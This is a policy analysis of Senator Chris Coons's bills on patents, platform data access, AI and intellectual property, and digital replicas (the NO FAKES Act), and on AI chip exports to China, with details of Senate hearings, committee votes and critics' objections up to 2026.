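PREVAIL is the successor to the STRONGER Patents Act, and IP Update's *Coons and Tillis Introduce Two Bills Intended to Change Patent Landscape* (2023) calls it essentially the same bill. The bill concerns the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of specialist judges inside the patent office. Congress created the board in 2011 so that companies could challenge doubtful patents without the expense of a full trial. Anyone can ask the board to cancel a patent on the ground that the invention was not new or was obvious, most commonly through a procedure called inter partes review.

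Coons argues that large companies use the board to wear down inventors, often while fighting the same patent in court. When he introduced the bill in June 2023, his office said that in about 80 percent of the reviews that reached a final decision, the board canceled at least one of the challenged claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. But the patents that reach a final decision are likely to be weaker than average, because companies choose which patents to challenge, the board turns down many requests, and other cases settle.

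PREVAIL would make several changes, which his office explains in Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Promoting and Respecting Economically Vital American Innovation Leadership (PREVAIL) Act*:

- Only someone with a business or financial reason to challenge a patent could request an inter partes review.
- A challenger would have to choose between the board and the courts for arguments based on earlier patents and publications, and would usually get only one attempt.
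- Companies that helped pay for a challenge could not bring another one later.
- The challenger would need "clear and convincing" evidence, as in court. At present it needs to show only that the patent is more likely than not to be invalid.
- Different judges would decide whether to accept a case and who wins it.

The higher standard of proof probably matters most. Supporters say inventors and investors should be able to rely on a patent once an expert examiner has approved it. But examiners have limited time and sometimes miss earlier inventions, and Congress created the board to correct those mistakes cheaply.

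Supporters include the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, medical device makers and the association of university technology transfer offices, according to AZBio's *PREVAIL Act Reintroduced* (2025). Their members often depend on a few valuable patents. Many large technology companies also own patents but are frequently sued over products with thousands of components, so they want to keep an inexpensive way to challenge weak patents. When Coons reintroduced the bill in May 2025, he called those exploiting the board "bad actors ranging from multinational corporations to overseas grifters", a description that is unfair to companies with a good defense.

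The PREVAIL Act has gone further than his other patent bills. The full Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 10 on November 21, 2024, while Coons chaired the IP subcommittee, according to Jenner & Block's *PREVAIL Act Advances to the Senate*. The one-vote margin was a poor sign for a bill that would need 60 votes in the full Senate. That Congress ended six weeks later without a floor vote.

The Trump administration then made some of the changes Coons wanted without going through Congress. Coke Morgan Stewart, who ran the patent office in early 2025, made it easier to refuse challenges when a court was already considering the same patent. The office later gave its director control of every decision to begin a review. Stewart (2026) said in *IP at a Crossroads* that requests for inter partes review fell and that challengers turned to reexamination, an older procedure in which an examiner reviews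 a patent again. Lee wanted the changes reversed and complained to Coons that the office had weakened the board.

In late 2025 Coons, Tillis and colleagues (2025) wrote to the new director, John Squires, supporting a proposed rule that would further limit challenges and asking him to support PREVAIL too. The bill and the office's policy have a similar purpose but differ on the director's power. PREVAIL would stop the director from refusing a case because of a pending lawsuit, since challengers would already have had to choose one forum. The bill would also protect the judges from political influence. Stewart herself gave the best argument for legislation when she said that a future director could undo everything the office has done.

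### RESTORE and court orders

The RESTORE Patent Rights Act concerns court orders that make a company stop using an invention after it loses to the patent owner in court. Judges once almost always issued these orders. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court told them to decide case by case, considering factors such as whether money would be adequate compensation and whether an order would harm the public. Owners who license their patents instead of making products have found such orders especially hard to get.

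Coons and Cotton would have courts presume that a patent owner should get a permanent injunction to stop infringement, unless the infringer shows why not. Supporters argue that without the threat of an injunction, a large company can use an invention without permission and treat any later damages as a cost of doing business. Opponents argue that a phone contains thousands of patented features, and the owner of one minor patent could threaten to halt sales of the whole phone and demand far more than the feature is worth. The presumption would leave judges some room to prevent this, but the owner would have a stronger position in settlement talks long before a judge ruled.

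The IP subcommittee heard both sides in December 2024, near the end of Coons's chairmanship. Osenga (2025), a law professor who testified in support, writes that the other witnesses included the head of the wireless power company NuCurrent and a representative of Lee's association.

By August 2026 all three bills were still in committee in both chambers, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's tracker, *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who leads two of the bills in the House, said in 2025 that they needed Trump's help to get past the House Judiciary Committee (Robertson, 2025, *Congress IP reformers relying on Trump support to pass bills*). Bills that do not become law by the end of 2026 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

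### The Privacy subcommittee and platform data

Coons's interest in AI widened in 2021, when Democrats took the Senate majority and he became chair of the Privacy subcommittee. On April 27, he and the ranking member, Nebraska Republican Ben Sasse, held a hearing on recommendation algorithms, which social media companies use to predict what each person will watch, click on or share, and to choose what to show them next. These algorithms were already among the most widely used forms of AI, although few people called them AI.

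Policy executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube described the controls their companies gave users and their efforts to reduce harmful posts. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argued that such measures could not solve the problem while the companies made money by holding people's attention. Joan Donovan, a Harvard researcher, testified about how misinformation spreads.

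Senators could not easily tell who was right, because the companies held most of the evidence. That December, after former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal research, Coons, Republican Rob Portman of Ohio and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota released a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They introduced it a year later.

Under the bill, university researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, which funds much academic science. If the foundation approved a project, a large platform would have to supply the data it needed under privacy and security rules. The bill would also protect researchers who collected public posts on their own from lawsuits by the platforms, and require companies to publish information about advertising, widely shared posts and their recommendation systems. The Federal Trade Commission, the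 main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce these duties.

In May 2022 Coons held another hearing on the subject. One witness was Brandon Silverman, a co-founder of CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading on Facebook. Silverman had worked at Facebook after it bought CrowdTangle, and could explain from experience how much outside research depended on a platform's cooperation.

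Coons's bill posed an obvious risk to privacy. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the center of Facebook's 2018 scandal, had obtained its data through an academic. The bill would screen projects and restrict how researchers handled data, but people might still object to having their posts studied without their consent. It would not dictate what platforms removed or recommended, which made it easier for Republicans worried about censorship to support. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana joined Coons in reintroducing it in June 2023, but it did not pass in that Congress either.

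### The 2023 hearings on AI and intellectual property

Coons chaired the IP subcommittee from early 2023 until January 2025. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, had led it in the previous Congress, and Tillis has led it since Republicans regained the majority. Coons is still a member, but Adam Schiff of California became the ranking Democrat.

He had started preparing for AI before he took over. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and Tillis asked the heads of the patent and copyright offices to set up a national commission on how the law should treat inventions and creative works made with AI.

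His first AI hearing, on June 7, 2023, dealt with patents. The most basic issue was whether an AI system could be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system as the sole inventor of both. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2022 that the law requires a human inventor, and in April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

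Ryan Abbott, the law professor who had represented Thaler, told the subcommittee that the law should allow patents on inventions made by AI, with the rights going to a person or company. Otherwise, he argued, businesses might hide AI's role or keep useful discoveries secret. Laura Sheridan of Google and Corey Salsberg of the drug company Novartis described AI as a tool that human inventors use. The other witnesses were John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, and Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organization that works on technological competition with China.

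The more pressing question for companies was how much a person had to contribute when AI did part of the work. A chemist might choose a disease to treat, have an AI system propose a thousand molecules, and test the best ten. If the chemist did not count as the inventor, nobody could patent the resulting drug. The patent office said in February 2024 that such inventions could qualify if a human had contributed significantly. In November 2025, it replaced that guidance with a simpler statement that AI is a tool and the usual rules apply.

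In practice, Coons has accepted that inventors must be human and has concentrated on making inventions in AI easier to patent. He did not follow the hearing with a bill to recognize AI inventors. PERA would change what people can patent, and PREVAIL would change how others can challenge a patent, but neither would change who can be an inventor.

The second hearing, on July 12, was about copyright. Coons opened it with a song that AI tools had made to imitate Frank Sinatra. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or music, train their systems on enormous collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. The central dispute was whether this training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

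Karla Ortiz, an illustrator suing the image generator company Stability AI, said that developers had taken artists' work without consent, credit or payment. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that training was a lawful way for a system to learn general patterns, and that the company had let artists withdraw their images from future training. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thought that training would often be fair use, but not when a system reproduced the works it had learned from. Dana Rao of Adobe said that his company had trained its image generator on licensed and public domain pictures, which showed that a developer could build one without using the work of artists who had not agreed.

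Coons has been more cautious about AI training than about most intellectual property questions. By August 2026 the Senate had two bills that would help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their work. The TRAIN Act would let owners subpoena records, and the CLEAR Act would require developers to notify the Copyright Office of the works they used. The IPO tracker doesn't list Coons as a sponsor of either bill. He may have been waiting for the courts to decide what counts as fair use, but his caution is odd because he usually favors stronger rights for owners and both bills would require only disclosure.

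Coons found more agreement between a record company and a software company on imitation than on training. Jeffrey Harleston, the general counsel of Universal Music Group, asked Congress for a national right to protect artists' voices and likenesses, which copyright does not cover. Rao proposed a narrower right against AI impersonation. Three months later, Coons released the first draft of the NO FAKES Act.

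## AI bills and public positions, from the 2023 deepfake draft to late 2026

In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song performed by AI copies of the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Copyright does not cover voices, and state laws on imitating them vary widely. Coons's office has cited the song as an example of why the country needs the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, according to Paubox's *what is the no fakes act*. The act is Coons's main AI bill, and he has rewritten it several times to win over companies and senators who objected to earlier versions.

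### Four versions

Coons published the first version in October 2023 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thom Tillis. It was a discussion draft, which senators circulate to collect comments before they introduce a bill.

He chaired a hearing on the draft on April 30, 2024. The British singer FKA twigs told senators that she had made an AI version of herself to speak to fans in other languages, and that she wanted to control it herself. Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music, also supported a federal right. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, wanted clear exemptions for filmmakers. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, warned that the draft was too broad and should focus on replicas that deceive people.

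The four senators introduced the bill that July. It now let a platform avoid liability by removing a replica after a complaint and telling the person who posted it. The Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas the same year. In April 2025 the sponsors introduced a new version, which YouTube supported. Coons said it addressed free speech concerns and capped liability, according to techyes' *Youtube is supporting the no fakes act targeting unauthorized ai replicas*.

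Neither bill passed. The current bill, S. 4591, dates from May 20, 2026, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts it as the fourth version in about three years. Coons sponsors it with seven Democratic and eight Republican co-sponsors. According to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the new version added a way for people to contest a removal, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical changes for music streaming services.

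### What the 2026 bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended by the Judiciary Committee, defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. The definition applies only if the person did not actually perform or the replica changed the fundamental character of a real performance. It would therefore exclude a human impressionist's performance and an ordinary remix approved by the copyright owner.

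Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorize replicas of themselves. A living person could license the right but not sell it, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A license would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. A child's license could last no more than five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. These limits would not apply where a union contract covered digital replicas.

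The right would pass to a person's heirs for ten years after death. They could then renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they were still publicly using the voice or likeness. Performers' families could do this easily, since having an old recording or film on sale would count as use.

The bill would forbid making an unauthorized replica available to the public, or offering a product designed or marketed mainly for producing unauthorized replicas of specific people. A general image or voice generator would be legal even if some customers misused it, which may help explain why OpenAI endorsed the bill. Making a replica and keeping it private would also be legal.

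There are exemptions for:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the subject;
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person really took part;
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest";
- fleeting or negligible uses;
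- advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to them.

None of these exemptions would cover sexually explicit replicas.

Coons's bill would treat voice and likeness as intellectual property, so platforms could not use Section 230 as a defense against claims under the new right. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it has an exception for intellectual property.

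### A cloned voice, from complaint to outcome

Suppose someone clones a singer's voice for a new song and uploads the song to a video platform. The singer, or a record company with an exclusive contract, would send a notice to the agent the platform had registered with the Copyright Office. The notice would identify the singer and the song, and state a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorized and that no exemption applied. It would need a signature, which could be electronic.

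To protect itself from a lawsuit, the platform would have to take the song down as soon as technically and practically feasible, and tell both the singer and the uploader. It would also have to remove matching copies that users uploaded later. Platforms would find these with a digital fingerprint, an identifying code generated from the file. If someone altered the song enough to avoid a match, the singer might have to complain again.

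If the uploader did nothing, the song would stay down. The singer could also ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader, and would have three years to sue after discovering the violation. The uploader would be liable only if they knew the singer had not agreed or deliberately avoided finding out. Someone who had cloned the voice without asking would have trouble denying they knew. Labeling the song as AI-generated would not be a defense.

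An uploader who thought the song was a parody could send a counter-notice. It would have to include a signature witnessed in person by a notary, a name and address, an explanation under penalty of perjury, and consent to be sued in federal court. The platform could then restore the song after at least 14 days unless the singer had sued by then, in which case the song would stay down while a judge decided whether it was a parody.

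Under the bill, a violator would pay the injured party minimum damages or the injured party's actual losses plus the violator's profits, whichever is greater.

| Who breaks the law | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that has tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that has not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
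| Any other company or organization | $25,000 per work |

A platform would face the $750,000 figure often mentioned in news reports only if it lacked a working removal system. It could then reach that amount quickly, since 150 unauthorized plays at $5,000 each would be enough. The court could add punitive damages for willful violations, and if the singer won, the defendant would also have to pay the singer's legal fees.

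### Free speech and the risk of over-removal

After the committee vote, the technology industry group NetChoice objected that the bill would give platforms a financial reason to remove lawful material, make it too hard for creators to contest removals, and fail to create a uniform national standard (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill's text supports all three criticisms to some extent.

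Under the bill, a platform that left up a video it believed to be parody could owe at least $25,000 if a court disagreed, but it would owe the creator nothing for removing a lawful parody. The sponsors did limit liability to actual damages for a platform that reasonably believed something was not a digital replica. That protection would not cover a platform that recognized a replica but reasonably thought it was satire, which is harder to judge and matters more for political speech.

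The rules for contesting a removal also favor the complainant, who could sign electronically, while the uploader would need a notary. An anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity to contest a removal, and even then the platform would not have to restore the video. A two-week delay could also make satire about a recent event, such as a debate, less relevant.

The sponsors' best answer is the penalty for false complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented that a replica was unauthorized, or that no exemption applied, would owe at least $25,000 per notice. Failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as knowing misrepresentation. The penalty should make record companies and celebrities careful about sending automated complaints. It would do less to stop an angry person with little money, because the uploader would still have to sue to collect.

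The bill would override some state laws on digital replicas in creative works, but not those that existed on January 2, 2025. States could also regulate sexual and election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that helped inspire Coons's bill, would therefore remain in force, and a company would still have to check the rules in several states.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have criticized earlier drafts as too broad. The bill is still so broad partly because Coons wants to give people control over replicas of themselves as well as protect the public from deception. A clearly labeled song in a cloned voice might fool nobody and still take work from the singer. That is a good argument for covering commercial music and advertising, but a weaker one for covering a user's video about a politician, where labeling would prevent much of the harm.

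The sponsors could fix some of these problems without giving up the main right by letting uploaders sign electronically and extending the protection for reasonable mistakes to parody and the other exemptions. The committee's amendment instead addressed narrower complaints. It protected people whose replica resembled someone by pure coincidence, unless the person it resembled was well known and had a commercially valuable voice or likeness. It also exempted characters that players create in video games from the rules on user uploads.

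The bill's supporters include most of the entertainment business. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the three largest record companies, Disney, the Motion Picture Association and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have endorsed it, as have YouTube, TikTok, OpenAI and IBM. SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter. RIAA's *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026) also claims support from the White House's legislative framework for AI. YouTube already matches uploads against copyrighted recordings, so it would probably find the fingerprint rule easier to follow than a small competitor would.

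### The committee vote and Cruz's objection

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. Coons, Blackburn and Manfredi (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, all called the vote unanimous. It was a voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, so "unanimous" is fair if it means that nobody forced a recorded vote. But four senators still expressed reservations at the meeting: Democrat Alex Padilla of California and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri. Lee warned that the bill might chill free speech. Padilla thought the new version was much better but still wanted changes for streaming services, video games and smaller platforms.

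On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, saying that the bill was not ready and might cover AI videos like those Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He offered to keep working on it with Blackburn.

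The exemption for satire would probably protect The Onion in court. Cruz had a better point that a nervous platform might remove satire as soon as it received a complaint, before any case reached court. Raw Story reported that he had voted for the bill in committee, but the voice vote left no record of his position. His objection was consistent with the concerns he had raised in June.

Frustrated, Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to the hearings, technical advice and committee work behind it. He was right that few AI bills had received as much preparation. But any senator can block a request for unanimous consent, and several had said publicly that they wanted changes.

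Cruz and Blackburn had also been fighting about AI for more than a year. In 2025 they fell out over a proposed five-year block on state AI laws. In 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House on a larger package that would override some state laws and include both the NO FAKES Act and online protections for children. Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. Blackburn had helped Coons gain Republican support, but working with her tied his bill to her quarrel with Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee.

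If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January, Coons will have to reintroduce it without Tillis. The new Democratic majority could schedule an ordinary debate and vote, which Cruz could delay but not block alone. This process would take days of Senate time, and the bill would still need 60 votes.

### Chips for China and deepfakes in elections

Coons's other major AI bill concerns the chips used to train and run AI systems. In December 2025 he introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act with Pete Ricketts, who chairs the East Asia subcommittee on which Coons is the ranking member.

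For 30 months, the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licenses to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chip more advanced than those the government already allowed them to buy. After that, the department would have to brief Congress before loosening the rules. The limit for China at the time was roughly the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.

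The senators argued that American companies lead in AI partly because they have more and better chips, and that selling the best ones to China would help its military and its technology companies. Within days, Trump moved to lift the limit that the bill would have written into law. He announced that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue.

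Nvidia argues that export restrictions hand the Chinese market to local competitors such as Huawei and encourage China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American products. That could well happen over ten years, but the objection is weaker against a 30-month ban, because Chinese manufacturers cannot quickly replace the most advanced chips and China was already trying hard to become self-sufficient. A fixed limit would also become stricter every year as chips improved, so officials might end up blocking products that no longer offered much of an advantage.

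The bill had not become law on its own by September 30, when Cruz described his law against publishing sexual images without consent as the only major AI bill enacted in this Congress. Coons's likely promotion on the Foreign Relations Committee would let him hold hearings on competition with China and question officials about chip sales, but he could not bring the bill to a committee vote himself because the Senate Banking Committee handles export controls.

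In September 2023 Coons also joined Klobuchar, the lead sponsor, and Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins in proposing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, including deepfakes, when it is meant to influence an election or raise money. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it did not pass. It is narrower than the NO FAKES Act because it covers only deceptive material. This avoids part of the free speech problem, but officials would have to decide what is deceptive in the middle of a campaign.

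### His warnings about AI

Coons's bills deal with particular harms, but in 2026 he began to speak about AI more broadly and with more alarm. On September 14, CNN's Kasie Hunt asked him whether the country had "sleepwalked into a crisis". He replied that it was hard to call it sleepwalking "when we're actively running into a crisis", according to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026). He pointed to the speed of the technology and the billions of dollars going into data centers. He also said AI could raise electricity bills, strain water supplies and eliminate jobs while enriching the people who run the companies.

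Coons compared AI to social media, which he thought Congress had failed to regulate before it changed American life. He had spent years on a bill to open the platforms' data to researchers, but it had not passed.

Coons also noted that the heads of three competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, were calling for safeguards. He thought they were "scared by their own inventions". He acknowledged that people might not take the executives at their word, but argued that their agreement should still push Congress to act. This is a reasonable case for urgency, but it does not establish which safeguards Congress should adopt, and the companies have an obvious interest in rules that suit them. The same day, Trump dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity and called himself the country's "hoax buster".

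Coons said he hoped Congress would respond "before we have a disaster on our hands". In the remarks Raw Story reported, he did not name a bill that would do so or say whether the government should license the most powerful AI systems, require independent safety tests or pause their development. Nine days later, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The NO FAKES Act would not stop companies from building such a system, and the SAFE Chips Act would restrict only who could buy American chips.
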